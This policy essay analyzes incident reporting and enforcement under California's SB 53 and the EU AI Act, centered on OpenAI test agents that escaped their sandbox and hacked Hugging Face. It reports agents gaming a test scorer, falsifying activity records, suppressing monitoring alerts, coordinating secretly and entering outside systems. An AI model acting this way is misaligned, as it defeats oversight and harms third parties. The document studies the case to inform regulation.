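According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the leaders who handled the July 5 incident did not know about the message board that another team had noticed in May, or did not understand its significance. They treated the incident as an ordinary security problem and fixed the flaws they had found.

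The public record doesn't show when Cal OES or the AI Office first heard about these events. KQED's *How OpenAI's Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* reports that an OpenAI spokesperson told Bloomberg the company had been in touch with law enforcement and other government authorities, but it gives no names or dates. Some officials may therefore have known before July 21.

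OpenAI and the state of California also disagree about how OpenAI found out. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, which opened the state's lawsuit against OpenAI in November, says that by OpenAI's own account, the company learned it had lost control only when Hugging Face told it. OpenAI's technical report says that an internal alert started the investigation, and that OpenAI then contacted Hugging Face about stolen credentials it had found among the agents' files. By either account, OpenAI recognized its part in the break-in about a week after the break-in ended.

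Outside investigators could examine only part of what happened. For METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), three researchers spent six days at OpenAI. Two were from METR, a nonprofit that studies dangerous AI capabilities, and one was from Redwood Research, an AI safety organization. They analyzed about 1,300 transcripts and more than 70,000 messages and files, relying heavily on AI to read them. They found that roughly 1,200 agents had used an improvised message board and that about 700 of them joined the attack. The agents' main aim seems to have been to learn how the test's automated scorer worked so they could cheat it.

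But OpenAI limited the investigation to June 26 through July 13, which left out the events of May, and METR agreed not to examine how well the company had investigated or responded. The investigation therefore can't establish who at OpenAI should have told an authority, or when. OpenAI could also redact non-public information, though METR says no redactions were important to its conclusions except those it notes. METR took no payment but used about $400,000 of free computing credits from OpenAI. It also says that worry about discouraging other companies from inviting investigators in affected some judgment calls in drafting, but that it stands by its findings.

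### Did SB 53 require a report?

Three of the four kinds of critical safety incident in SB 53 clearly don't cover this case. The clauses on model weights and loss of control require death or bodily injury, and there is no sign of either. The third kind concerns catastrophic risk. The agents' conduct was of a type that can qualify, since they carried out a cyberattack without human oversight and evaded their developer's control, but the harm was far below the scale the act requires.

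The remaining clause, on deception, is harder to apply, because an event must satisfy every element in the table below.

| Element | Reason to think the event met it | Reason to doubt it |
|---|---|---|
| Deceptive techniques against the developer | Agents falsified parts of their own activity records in about 7 percent of the transcripts METR evaluated | The changes were small, and the agents wanted to fool the test's scorer |
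| Subverting controls or monitoring | Agents defeated the barriers that isolated them | They did this largely by exploiting software flaws, which is not obviously deception |
| Outside an evaluation designed to elicit the behavior | The test asked agents to attack assigned software, not to deceive OpenAI or attack another company | They were taking a hacking test with safeguards switched off |
| Materially increased catastrophic risk | OpenAI called the event a "warning shot" for itself and the world | Nobody was hurt, and the agents were pursuing a narrow goal |

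California officials took the narrower view. At a legislative hearing on August 10, Jonathan Snow, a deputy director at Cal OES, said the hack "did not meet the threshold" for a report, according to Mission Local, a San Francisco news site. A spokesperson for the office later said that SB 53 is not meant to require a report of every cybersecurity incident at an AI company. In the remarks Mission Local quotes, neither explained which requirement for a report the hack did not meet.

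KQED's explanation is that the law excludes the kind of evaluation OpenAI was running. That goes further than the text, which excludes only an evaluation "designed to elicit this behavior". If a company tests whether a model can hack one program and the model instead attacks an unrelated business, the company probably did not design the test to elicit that attack. The exclusion is even less relevant to the events of May, which happened while OpenAI was training models on tasks such as filling in a spreadsheet.

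The state's conclusion is still defensible, mainly because the agents relied more on breaking in than on deceiving anyone. But the best evidence against it is METR's finding about falsified records, which became public 16 days after Snow spoke. Unless Cal OES had already received that finding privately, it judged the deception clause without it.

When a reporting law leaves the developer to decide whether an event qualifies, the authority has difficulty checking that decision, because it normally gets the details it needs from the report itself. SB 53's findings, as archived by AGORA, also describe incident reporting as a way to monitor AI's impacts after deployment, but this event mainly involved a model that OpenAI had never deployed.

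### Did European law require one?

The AI Act defines a serious incident more broadly than California does. Its definition covers death and serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, breaches of laws protecting fundamental rights, and serious harm to property or the environment. Hugging Face is probably not critical infrastructure, and the known harm to people or property was limited. But the EU Code sets a five-day deadline for reporting serious cybersecurity breaches and expressly includes cyberattacks, so its drafters evidently thought an event like this one could be a serious incident.

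The main obstacle is that the AI Act regulates models that a provider places on the European market, and OpenAI attributes most of the break-in to its internal prototype. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach*, points out that Europe's rules may not cover that model. The EU has a stronger claim over GPT-5.6 Sol, because it was already on sale. According to OpenAI's technical report, agents using GPT-5.6 Sol ran code on one of Hugging Face's servers and copied some private data into a public dataset. OpenAI could answer that the version it tested, without the usual safeguards, was not the product it sold. But if providers could avoid reporting by changing a model's settings, they would rarely have to report an accident during testing.

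cep's *The OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident*, from a European policy think tank, asks the Commission to clarify how it will treat serious incidents that occur before a model reaches the market. It compares AI unfavorably with aviation, where independent accident investigators examine crashes of test flights as well as those of certified aircraft.

Brando Benifei, who led the European Parliament's work on the AI Act, publicly complained that the EU had learned of the break-in from a company blog post, and urged the AI Office to use its powers more actively. The Chinese business outlet Yicai reported the complaint in *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段* (高, 2026). The EU could have learned of the break-in this way even if OpenAI complied fully, because the five-day reporting period starts when a company becomes aware that its model was involved. OpenAI became aware on July 20, so a report would have been due by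 July 25, and the blog post appeared on July 21. The Commission also could not yet fine a company for failing to report, because its enforcement powers began on August 2.

### Would a shorter deadline have helped?

A reporting deadline has no effect until an event starts it, and in this case it could plausibly have started on any of four dates. The next table shows when a report would have been due if the event on each date had qualified. New York's law, which is not yet in force, defines an incident as California's does, so its 72-hour deadline alone would not have led to a report about Hugging Face.

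| What OpenAI knew, and when | 72 hours (New York) | 5 days (EU Code, serious cyber breach) | 15 days (California) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agents were online without permission (about May 26) | May 29 | May 31 | June 10 |
| A hacking test had caused a security alert (June 27) | June 30 | July 2 | July 12 |
| Agents had taken over an internal service (July 5) | July 8 | July 10 | July 20 |
| Agents had probably attacked Hugging Face (July 20) | July 23 | July 25 | August 4 |

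The break-in began on July 11. If the reporting clock started only when OpenAI linked its agents to the break-in at Hugging Face, every deadline fell after the company had disclosed the incident publicly. If it started with the July 5 takeover, New York's and Europe's deadlines would have expired before the break-in, and California's a week after it ended. Starting the clock at the June 27 alert instead of the July 20 discovery brings a report forward by 23 days, compared with 12 days for cutting the deadline from 15 days to 72 hours.

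A reporting deadline measured in days would not have interrupted the attack. The agents went from first extracting confidential data from Hugging Face to running commands on its servers in less than 12 hours, and the attack was over within two and a half days. SB 53's 24-hour rule would not have applied, because it covers only incidents that pose an imminent risk of death or serious injury. OpenAI also could not have reported the attack, because it had not noticed it.

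### What could an authority have done with an earlier report?

SB 53 does not let Cal OES stop a test. If it had received a report in early June, the office could have asked OpenAI questions, alerted the Attorney General, or warned other companies. The AI Office has had stronger powers since August 2. According to 高, it can demand documents, evaluate a model and order a company to take corrective measures, but in June it could do none of these.

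A warning to Hugging Face might have been useful. OpenAI's technical report says that in May, during unrelated training, agents had used other people's Hugging Face accounts. But OpenAI found no evidence that this activity led to the July break-in, and it may have worked out what happened in May only later. A report written in May might have said little more than that some agents had reached the internet. A list of known software flaws would not have been enough either, because on July 5 and 6 OpenAI blocked the flaws it knew about, and the agents found another way out within two days.

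An outside reader would have been most useful for asking why agents in separate tests kept communicating with one another. Different people at OpenAI had each seen part of this pattern, but the leaders handling the July incident had not put the information together. A duty to report such events could have helped even if nobody at the authority read the report, because someone at OpenAI would have had to collect the observations from May and June in one place. This benefit would come through the planning route, which doesn't require the state to act quickly or have expertise.

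An authority could also have connected the two companies' investigations. Between July 13 and July 19, OpenAI's agents returned to OpenAI's own network and eventually gained administrator access to a research cluster. Hugging Face, meanwhile, had evidence from its own investigation that included the name of an OpenAI server. An office with both this evidence and a report of the July 5 takeover might have matched them before July 20. It is unclear when Hugging Face recognized the name. SB 53 also requires only frontier developers to report. A victim can file a report as a member of the public, but Cal OES doesn't have to review it.

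Officials acted after the public announcements. In August, 15 state attorneys general demanded that OpenAI preserve its records and stop the testing that had led to the breach. OpenAI had already disabled the test. The Pennsylvania Attorney General's *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI* describes the model as released, although it was a prototype that OpenAI had used only internally.

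Early reports also contain mistakes. OpenAI's first announcement (2026) described the prototype as a "pre-release" model, but a week later the company explained that it had never planned to release the model. The announcement also said the agents were trying to get the test's solutions, whereas METR later concluded that they were mainly trying to understand the scorer. According to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026), the message board became public only on August 5, in a conference presentation. The EU Code's follow-up reports allow for such corrections and additions, whereas the single short statement that SB 53 requires would have preserved the early errors.

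### The incidents that came out later

When KQED wrote about the break-in in July, only OpenAI and Anthropic had publicly disclosed that models had escaped containment. KQED warned that Google DeepMind, Meta and others may also have had incidents they had not disclosed. Mission Local reported that by early September, Anthropic and Meta had both disclosed cases of their AI systems gaining unauthorized access to other organizations' systems. SB 53 had not required the companies to report those cases either.

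In early September, Reuters linked OpenAI to a May incident, unmentioned for months, in which agents hijacked a German website. The Next Web's *OpenAI has filed an EU incident report on the hijacked German wiki* reports that the Commission confirmed the filing and described it as part of continuing contact with the company. It was the first serious incident report since the Commission gained the power to fine. The filing suggests that Europe's broader rules can prompt a report of an event that California's rules don't cover. It does not show that they do so quickly, because the hijacking had happened more than three months earlier and it is not public when OpenAI recognized its agents' involvement.

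The largest number appears in California's complaint, which says OpenAI recently admitted to the Attorney General's office that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. The complaint also describes attacks on a foreign government's health databases and on databases of widely used code. It accuses OpenAI of refusing to give details of all the incidents it knows about, and of answering subpoenas mostly with public material and redacted messages. These are one side's allegations in a lawsuit. The complaint's introduction does not define a loss of control or give the period the incidents cover, and some of them may have been trivial. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and other third-party impact from misaligned models* maintains that the Hugging Face break-in is the most severe case the company has identified.

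Even so, the 80 cases show how little the reporting threshold reveals. An investigator learned of them by questioning the company after a scandal. The count also includes only what OpenAI noticed, and its staff had misjudged important signals for weeks. A developer with weaker monitoring would have a lower count and look safer. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident METR urges independent root cause investigations* reports that METR has documented dozens more incidents across all the major AI companies. These figures are a poor basis for estimating an industry-wide rate, but they are enough to reject the idea that few reports mean few incidents.

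### How broad should the definition be?

Defining an incident by injury excludes most of the events that could warn of a worse one. Every sign that OpenAI missed between May and July was harmless at the time. California's 2024 bill, which Newsom vetoed, had different reporting requirements. Its sponsor, State Senator Scott Wiener, told Mission Local that it would have covered the Hugging Face incident. OpenAI opposed that bill but has since asked the state to strengthen SB 53 (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*).

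Cal OES reasonably argues that not every security problem at an AI company deserves a report. A stolen laptop or a phishing email is not evidence that the company's models are dangerous. Agents also try forbidden shortcuts constantly, and an office that received a report of every attempt would soon stop reading them. The number of incidents would also depend heavily on how they are counted, because the July event could be one incident or 1,200, if each agent's misconduct counted separately.

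But a moderately broad definition might not overwhelm the office with reports. Suppose, for illustration, that five developers each lost control of their agents 80 times a year, producing 400 reports, or about eight a week. A few specialists could sort that many short reports, though they could not investigate them all. The number could grow quickly as companies run more agents for longer, so the office would need a way to separate urgent reports from routine ones.

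One reasonable test is whether a model has entered someone else's system without permission. This would have covered the attack on Hugging Face, the German website and the cases at Anthropic and Meta, but not ordinary office security. Developers could report such events within a few days and log lesser ones, such as escapes that stayed inside the company, for the authority to inspect or receive each month. METR has urged companies to log incidents systematically and to have independent researchers investigate the most serious. In its technical report, OpenAI also promises an internal system for ranking misbehavior by severity and determining who must be told, so the company will be doing much of the sorting anyway.

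This line would still have excluded the warning of July 5, when the agents had taken over only OpenAI's own service. Including it would have required urgent reports of serious internal takeovers too, which are harder to define. Singer, Ziosi and colleagues treat how incident information is sorted as one of the early design choices that will shape how California manages AI risks for years.

### What has Cal OES received?

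The number of reports Cal OES has received under SB 53 is not public. The office has a confidential online portal for developers and the public, linked from the state cybersecurity unit's page, *California Cybersecurity Integration Center*. It has also hired at least one specialist, Michael Chen, who helped write the guide by Singer, Ziosi and colleagues. At the August hearing, Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the privacy and consumer protection committee, said it was unclear whether anyone was complying with SB 53.

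The first annual summary from Cal OES, due from January 2027, may not resolve this, because it will be anonymized and aggregated. The act, as published on CounselStack, also forbids Cal OES to include anything that would compromise trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security. A summary that lists no critical safety incidents for 2026 would be consistent with the office's reading of the law, even though one developer admitted that year to losing control of its agents more than 80 times. Legislators would learn more if Cal OES also said how many reports it received that fell below the threshold, and how many times it asked developers about events they had not reported.

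## Do authorities act when a developer breaks its word?

In November 2026 California Attorney General Rob Bonta sued OpenAI over the Hugging Face break-in and similar incidents, but he relied on laws much older than SB 53 and apparently did not sue the company for breaking its safety framework. Nine months earlier, a watchdog group had accused OpenAI of violating SB 53, and Bonta's office would not say whether it was investigating. The European Commission has been able to fine developers since August, but so far seems to have used its new powers mainly to ask questions. A single fine under SB 53 is less than a large developer saves by skipping a short delay, so legal pressure in California depends mostly on what courts can order and lawsuits can uncover.

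### What the state has to prove

A company's voluntary safety promise is usually not a contract with the public, but the state can still act if the promise was deceptive. California's Unfair Competition Law prohibits unlawful, unfair and fraudulent business practices. Under that law, a statement can be fraudulent if it is likely to deceive the public, even if the state can't name anyone who relied on it. But a company that promised a test, sincerely meant to run it, and dropped the plan a year later can argue that it deceived no one.

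SB 53 removes that defense. To win a case over a broken commitment, the Attorney General has to show that the company is a large frontier developer, that its framework contained the commitment at the time, and that the company did not keep it. The state doesn't have to show that anyone was hurt or misled. The act's exception for reasonable statements made in good faith covers what a company says about its risks and its compliance, not whether it complied. On this wording, a developer that breaks a commitment because it honestly misread its own framework still violates the act, although the penalty depends on severity and might be lower for such a mistake.

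Of these, the commitment is likely to be the hardest to prove, even when its wording is firmer than "may consider". If a framework promises a safeguard under certain conditions, the state has to establish what those conditions mean and whether they were met, and the developer holds most of the evidence on both.

A promise can also become binding through negotiation. Shopifreaks' *California attorney general Rob Bonta investigates OpenAI over the Hugging Face hack* (2026), summarizing Politico's reporting, reports that Bonta signed a binding agreement with OpenAI when he cleared its corporate restructuring in 2025. The agreement commits the company to security measures, including an internal committee that reviews the safety and security of each model. It covers only OpenAI, but the state had a say in its terms, unlike those of a framework under SB 53.

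### The allegation over GPT-5.3-Codex

The first public accusation under SB 53 came about five weeks after the act took effect. In early February 2026 OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a model for writing software. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said it was the first model to reach the "high" level for cybersecurity in the company's safety framework, the Preparedness Framework. Nolan (2026) reports in *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law* that the framework requires special safeguards for models at that level, meant to stop a model from deceiving people, sabotaging safety research or hiding what it can do. The Midas Project, a group that monitors AI companies, said OpenAI did not appear to have put those safeguards in place before the release.

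OpenAI denied breaking the law. It argued that the framework requires the extra safeguards only when a model combines high cyber capability with long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently for long periods. It conceded that the wording was "ambiguous" but pointed out that it had explained its reading in the safety report published with the model. It also said, based on indirect tests and the judgment of internal experts, that GPT-5.3-Codex had not shown long-range autonomy.

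A court would have to decide both what the text means and what happened. On the text, Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode, wrote that the criteria did not look ambiguous to him. In contract cases, courts often interpret an unclear clause against whoever drafted it, which would make OpenAI's concession very damaging to its case. But courts also tend to give a narrow reading to laws that impose penalties, and if they treated frameworks the same way, the concession would help OpenAI. It seems unsettled which approach a court would take to a safety framework.

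The factual dispute is also hard to resolve. OpenAI acknowledged that it has no definitive way to measure long-range autonomy. The Midas Project replied that an earlier, less capable OpenAI model already led international benchmarks for completing tasks autonomously, so the company could not prove that the new one lacked the ability. Under SB 53, however, the state has the burden of proof. Scientific uncertainty about whether a condition has arisen therefore favors the developer in court, even though it might be a reason for more caution when developing the model.

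OpenAI explained its reading at release, which made the dispute visible, and an outside group compared the documents within days. But a promise offers little protection if the developer can decide what it means once keeping it becomes inconvenient. Tyler Johnston, who founded the Midas Project, called the alleged violation especially embarrassing because SB 53 requires so little. OpenAI could have avoided the argument by amending the sentence before the launch.

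Bonta's office told Nolan that it was committed to enforcing the state's laws, including those on AI, but could not comment on, confirm or deny any investigation. Prosecutors commonly take this position, which protects companies from rumors but leaves other developers not knowing whether the state accepted OpenAI's reading, rejected it or never examined it. In this case scrutiny worked quickly and with little effort, but the legal pressure that should have followed, if there was any, was not public.

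### California's lawsuit against OpenAI

The state moved faster after the Hugging Face break-in. The California Attorney General's *Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena on OpenAI* (2026) records that Bonta announced a formal investigation in August and served the subpoena at the end of September. Cheng (2026), in *Rob Bonta*, reported that Bonta's team was also "looking very closely" at Anthropic. Bonta filed the lawsuit on November 16, less than four months after OpenAI announced that its models were responsible for the break-in. Complex corporate investigations often take years.

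The complaint does not appear to allege a breach of SB 53. Its caption cites only the Unfair Competition Law and a section of the Civil Code that lets public authorities sue over a public nuisance. The state could still have used a breach of SB 53 to support its main claim, because the Unfair Competition Law treats a violation of another statute as an unlawful business practice. But *Vinyas's Shortform* (Vinyas, 2026), a post on the discussion forum LessWrong, summarizes the alleged violations one by one and mentions no breach of SB 53. *California sues OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack by its AI agents* (Stanciuc, 2026) also reports that the state wants $2,500 per violation, which is the Unfair Competition Law's figure, while SB 53's maximum is $1 million.

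According to Vinyas, the state accuses OpenAI of all three kinds of unfair competition. The alleged unlawful practice is the public nuisance. The alleged fraudulent practices include false assurances about safety and the agents' use of stolen or falsified credentials to enter other organizations' systems. The alleged unfair practice is developing highly capable models without safeguards to match the danger. In its separate nuisance claim, the state argues that the break-ins obstructed other people's use of their property and that OpenAI's testing continues to threaten anyone in California with an internet-connected device.

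Bonta has not publicly explained the choice of laws, but there are good reasons for it. SB 53 provides only for a penalty when a developer breaks its framework, while the older laws let a judge order a company to change its conduct and give up profits. The state's emergency office had already said that SB 53 did not require a report of the break-in, which would have made a claim about reporting awkward. A case under the older laws also doesn't depend on how carefully OpenAI worded its framework.

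The nuisance claim is less certain to succeed. Under California law, a public nuisance must affect a whole community or a considerable number of people. Hugging Face is one company, though Stanciuc reports that OpenAI has since warned dozens of other organizations that its agents entered their systems. A judge might accept that a threat to every connected device meets the requirement, or might find that argument too broad because it would also apply to much of the software industry.

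### OpenAI's statements as evidence

OpenAI's published safety statements are central to the California Attorney General's fraud claim. The Attorney General says OpenAI assured the public that it ran experimental tests under strict control and constant oversight, monitored its models robustly, and kept them in secure sandboxes. The Attorney General says these assurances were misleading because OpenAI removed safeguards from the models, ignored or missed signs that agents had escaped, and kept testing despite evidence that its containment was inadequate.

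The state also alleges that OpenAI failed to follow its own internal policies. Under the Unfair Competition Law, that failure is evidence that OpenAI's public description of its conduct was false, whereas under SB 53, breaking a published framework would itself be the offense. If the policies were unpublished, SB 53 might not apply to them.

Much will depend on what readers took the assurances to mean. Courts usually treat a vague boast, such as a claim to take safety seriously, as too indefinite to deceive anyone. A statement that tests run under constant oversight is more definite. OpenAI might argue that automated monitoring satisfied it, though a member of the public who read "oversight" probably imagined a person. Derek Johnson notes in CyberScoop's *California sues OpenAI over AI agents' summer hacking spree* (2026) that METR and similar groups have testified to Congress that many frontier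 developers rely mainly on other AI systems to watch the models they test.

The state also uses what OpenAI published after the break-in. *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (Boone, 2026) describes two examples. In early October, OpenAI reported that agents working inside the company had been able to suppress monitoring alerts and switch monitoring off. A month later, it published research finding that models become harder to supervise as they become more capable. Both disclosures were useful, and both now help the state argue that earlier assurances were false. Lawyers at other companies should conclude that it is risky to reassure the public without evidence, but they could also conclude that it is safer not to publish bad results. SB 53 limits that option by requiring large developers to publish summaries of their catastrophic-risk assessments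 when they release a model.

According to Boone, the state also says that OpenAI's partly redacted answers to its subpoenas left out details of incidents it knows about, and Bonta argues that this lack of transparency is why the true extent of the company's violations is unknown. If that is accurate, the state has struggled to learn what happened even with subpoenas, an identified incident and a great deal of publicity, none of which a reader of a safety framework has. Vinyas considers the accusation "pretty damning" if true, because OpenAI has publicly stressed transparency.

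OpenAI replied that the lawsuit singles it out for a problem every major AI laboratory has identified. Its spokesperson, Drew Pusateri, told Boone that since the break-in the company had published detailed technical and independent reports, strengthened its safeguards and created a framework for identifying agents that act against its instructions or goals. He also said OpenAI had engaged constructively with Bonta's office and would continue to share information. The two sides disagree about how much OpenAI has shared, and the redacted documents that could settle this are not public.

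The complaint about being singled out has some merit as a policy argument, since Anthropic and Meta have disclosed similar incidents and an order against OpenAI would not bind them. It is weaker as a legal defense, because a company cannot excuse misleading its customers by showing that its competitors have the same technical problem. The other developers may also have described their testing more cautiously.

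### Europe has started with questions

The European Commission can use its new powers without going to court first. These powers include requesting access to a developer's models (Stan, 2026, *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*). Under the AI Act, the Commission must find that a provider acted intentionally or negligently before fining it. But it can also fine a provider for ignoring a request for information or giving a misleading answer, without first proving that anything unsafe happened.

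The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on August 24. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* draws on the experience of a firm that represents providers in the EU. Mätzler writes that the office's approach was very cooperative before August. The requests show that the office now expects a provider to have worked out whether its model counts as general-purpose and whether it carries systemic risk, drafted the required documents and appointed a representative. It also expects the provider to have signed the EU Code or found another way to comply. The office also asked providers of the riskiest models about their duties under Article 55.

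These requests went to providers generally, whereas California's subpoena followed a scandal. A regulator that questions everyone can find a missing safeguard before it causes harm, and can compare companies' answers. The AI Office has also opened a complaint tool, a whistleblower tool and a reporting channel for companies that build on others' models, and appointed a lead scientific adviser to support testing. These steps make the office more likely to hear about a breach. It does not appear to have announced a fine or a corrective order against a provider of a general-purpose model by early December, but four months is too short a time to conclude that it won't.

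A more serious doubt is whether the AI Office has enough staff. Stan reports that its evaluation unit has 36 people. Suppose three of them need six weeks to study one model's documents and run some tests. Twelve such teams could review about 100 models a year, which would cover the major releases. But finding out whether a company's research network could contain a thousand cooperating agents would take far more effort, and the provider's own security staff missed the warning signs for weeks. The unit is probably large enough to catch a provider that skipped its paperwork or an obvious test, but it would have more trouble detecting that a complete set of documents was wrong.

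### What a breach costs

The size of a penalty matters only in comparison with what a developer gains by breaking its word. Suppose a framework requires a safety test that would delay a launch. A company that cares only about money will skip the test if

G > p × F,

where G is what it gains by avoiding the delay, F is the fine, and p is the probability that it ends up paying.

SB 53's maximum fine of $1 million per violation equals about 18 hours of revenue for a developer that takes in $500 million a year, the smallest that the law's fullest duties cover. The fine is a stronger deterrent than this comparison suggests, because a company that delays one model keeps selling its others. If the new model would add 10 percent to revenue, each day of delay would cost $137,000, and breaking a promise would pay off only if it avoided more than a week of delay. This assumes that the developer is certain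 to be caught.

It is not certain. If the chance that anyone notices the breach is 50 percent, the chance that the authority then sues is 40 percent, and the chance that it wins is 50 percent, then

p = 0.5 × 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.1.

These probabilities and the 10 percent gain in revenue are invented, but they show how quickly uncertainty reduces the expected penalty. The table applies them to a developer at the threshold and to one with $10 billion in revenue, assuming the maximum fine in each case. For simplicity, it uses 3 percent of revenue as the EU maximum for both, although the €15 million floor on that maximum could make it slightly higher for the smaller company.

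| | $500 million in revenue | $10 billion in revenue |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue per day | $1.4 million | $27 million |
| Cost of one day's delay | $137,000 | $2.7 million |
| SB 53 maximum, one violation | $1 million | $1 million |
| Longest delay it deters skipping, if payment is certain | 7 days | 9 hours |
| The same, with a 10 percent chance of payment | 18 hours | 53 minutes |
| EU maximum | $15 million | $300 million |
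| Longest delay it deters skipping, if payment is certain | 110 days | 110 days |
| The same, with a 10 percent chance of payment | 11 days | 11 days |

California's fixed maximum fine deters the largest companies least, and they are the most likely to have the most dangerous models. Europe's maximum is a percentage of revenue, so it rises with the size of the company. In the earlier example of a delayed model, the shortcut was worth $50 million. Under SB 53, one maximum fine would take away 2 percent of that gain, even if the state always won. In Europe, the company with $10 billion in revenue would lose money on average by taking the shortcut if its chance of paying the maximum exceeded one in six. Regulators seldom impose the maximum, though, so these figures are upper limits on deterrence.

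In California, the strength of the deterrent also depends heavily on how a court counts violations, which SB 53 does not specify. If a developer releases a model without a promised safeguard and leaves it on the market for 90 days, a judge could find one violation, with a penalty of up to $1 million, or one for each day, with penalties totaling up to $90 million.

Counting matters even more in the case against OpenAI. If each of the 80 losses of control that the company has admitted were one violation by each of the two OpenAI entities named as defendants, the penalty would be

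80 × 2 × $2,500 = $400,000.

If the court instead counted misled customers and found a million of them, the penalty at the same $2,500 each would be $2.5 billion for a single defendant. So the older law could be much weaker or much stronger than SB 53.

### Do court orders and later liability matter more?

Supporters of disclosure laws can reply that the fine is the least important consequence of a lawsuit. A judge can order a developer to change how it monitors its tests, and a developer that disobeys risks being held in contempt of court. The state also wants OpenAI to give up its profits from practices the state calls unfair. In principle, this would solve the problem in the table, because a company that gained more would owe more, but it is hard to work out how much a company profited from an inadequately monitored test of a prototype it never sold.

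The value of an order depends on what it requires and when the court issues it. Vinyas calls the changes California requests somewhat underspecified. Some other states suing OpenAI have made more specific requests, from disclosure of incidents to a halt on further evaluation or development of new models until third parties verify the safeguards. A commenter on Vinyas's post doubts that the case will move fast enough to matter unless California seeks a preliminary injunction, an order that applies while the case is under way. That seems right, because a final judgment in two or three years would concern testing methods that OpenAI had probably replaced, though it could set a rule for later cases.

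Discovery, in which each side can demand documents and sworn testimony from the other, may have an effect sooner. It could show what OpenAI's staff knew in May and June, which neither METR's investigation nor the company's own report fully established. A judge can also decide whether OpenAI's redactions are justified. But companies often persuade courts to seal sensitive documents, and a settlement could end the case before the public learns much.

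Private lawsuits add to the pressure. Only the Attorney General can seek SB 53's penalties, but others can use the Unfair Competition Law. Law360's *OpenAI Knew AI Was Rogue Before Hugging Face, Suit Says* reports that a public-interest law nonprofit sued OpenAI in late September over the attack. In Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026), four nonprofits ask a court for an order against Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX, the owner of xAI. Naming several developers answers OpenAI's objection about being singled out. Unlike the state, however, private plaintiffs under this law must have lost money or property as a result of the practice they challenge.

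The nonprofits rely mostly on the companies' own warnings, such as Anthropic chief executive Dario Amodei's estimate of a 25 percent chance that the future of AI goes "really, really badly". Plaintiffs could use safety frameworks the same way after a real disaster. A developer that had named a danger, specified a safeguard and then failed to use it would struggle to convince a jury that the harm was unforeseeable. American courts generally accept a breach of a company's own rules as evidence of negligence, though not as proof. The prospect of paying for the actual damage deters a large company much more than the prospect of paying $1 million.

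Liability is a limited deterrent in exactly the cases SB 53 is about. Suppose a developer worth $100 billion contributes to a catastrophe that does $1 trillion of damage. It can lose at most $100 billion, so liability gives it no financial reason to consider the other nine tenths of the damage. Insurance might not cover the rest. The Irreplaceable Education Fund quotes a filing in which Anthropic told investors that the whole insurance industry might be unable to cover the harm from a catastrophic AI incident. Liability also applies only after the harm has occurred, and only if the victims can show whose model was involved.

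Developers can also challenge the disclosure laws in court. xAI has sued in federal court to block a different California law, which requires developers to publish summaries of their training data. According to Sokhansanj's commentary for the Institute for Law & AI, xAI argues that the law unconstitutionally forces it to disclose trade secrets and compels its speech. Developers could raise the same arguments against safety-framework laws. OpenAI and Anthropic published the summaries instead of suing, so most of the industry may prefer to comply. But a developer facing a serious penalty under SB 53 would have more reason to challenge the act than one that only had to post a document.

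## Does pressure change what developers do?

Pressure changes what developers do, but few of the documented changes began with a legal duty. Most began with a company's own policy or an accident. The best-documented improvement is a set of safeguards against chemical and biological weapons that Anthropic introduced in May 2025, before California passed SB 53 or the EU published its Code. The laws have so far had a clearer effect on companies' documents than on their practice. Competitive pressure can also weaken safety. In February 2026 Anthropic dropped its promise to hold back models it couldn't make safe, mainly because it didn't expect its rivals to do the same.

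### Who could make a developer change?

Consumers could cancel their subscriptions, but no published study seems to have examined whether safety frameworks affect which chatbot people choose. Home Depot's customers apparently kept shopping there after its data breach, so a document about remote dangers probably influences very few consumers.

Business customers have more power because each contract is large and many firms already question their suppliers about security. OpenAI directs customers to its legal framework on a help page about the AI Act, so it evidently expects questions about the law. That suggests customers want a supplier that complies, but not necessarily the one with the best safeguards.

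Customers can also push against safeguards. In a personal essay, *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026), Holden Karnofsky, who led the 2026 rewrite of Anthropic's safety policy, describes the work behind the company's weapons safeguards. Staff had to handle complaints from customers whose harmless requests the filters had blocked, and decide on requests for exemptions. Customers notice immediately when a filter blocks a harmless request, but they bear almost none of the danger that the filter reduces.

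Investors could demand better safeguards if they feared a disaster or a lawsuit, as investors in mines may have done. For now, they may discourage caution more than they encourage it. Karnofsky expects that if Anthropic paused development alone, its competitors would find it easier to raise money and recruit. He was defending the company's decision not to promise a pause, but his prediction is plausible.

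The evidence is better for pressure from employees. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz gathers accounts of what Anthropic's staff used to say about its policy. Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong, recalls employees saying on more than a dozen occasions that the policy bound the company. Ruben Bloom recalls them citing the company's safety promises to justify working there. Both are critics reporting private conversations. Still, their accounts suggest that the policy helped Anthropic attract and keep people who had doubts about building its models, which gave the company a reason not to weaken it. Anthropic weakened the policy anyway, and Habryka points out that senior employees have become very rich, which may make them less willing to resign.

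Rival laboratories have probably had the most influence on whether companies adopt safety frameworks at all. GovAI counts 11 other companies that have adopted one since Anthropic published the first, and Anthropic regards this as a success of the "race to the top". Governments also put pressure on the companies at the Seoul summit, so imitation is only part of the explanation. Rivals can also lower standards. OpenAI's April 2025 Preparedness Framework allows the company to relax its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk model without comparable safeguards.

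### When writing a plan changed the work

Developers have responded to pressure by improving their practices, improving only their documents, ignoring their critics, or promising less. Anthropic's weapons safeguards are the clearest case of improved practices and the main evidence from AI for the planning route.

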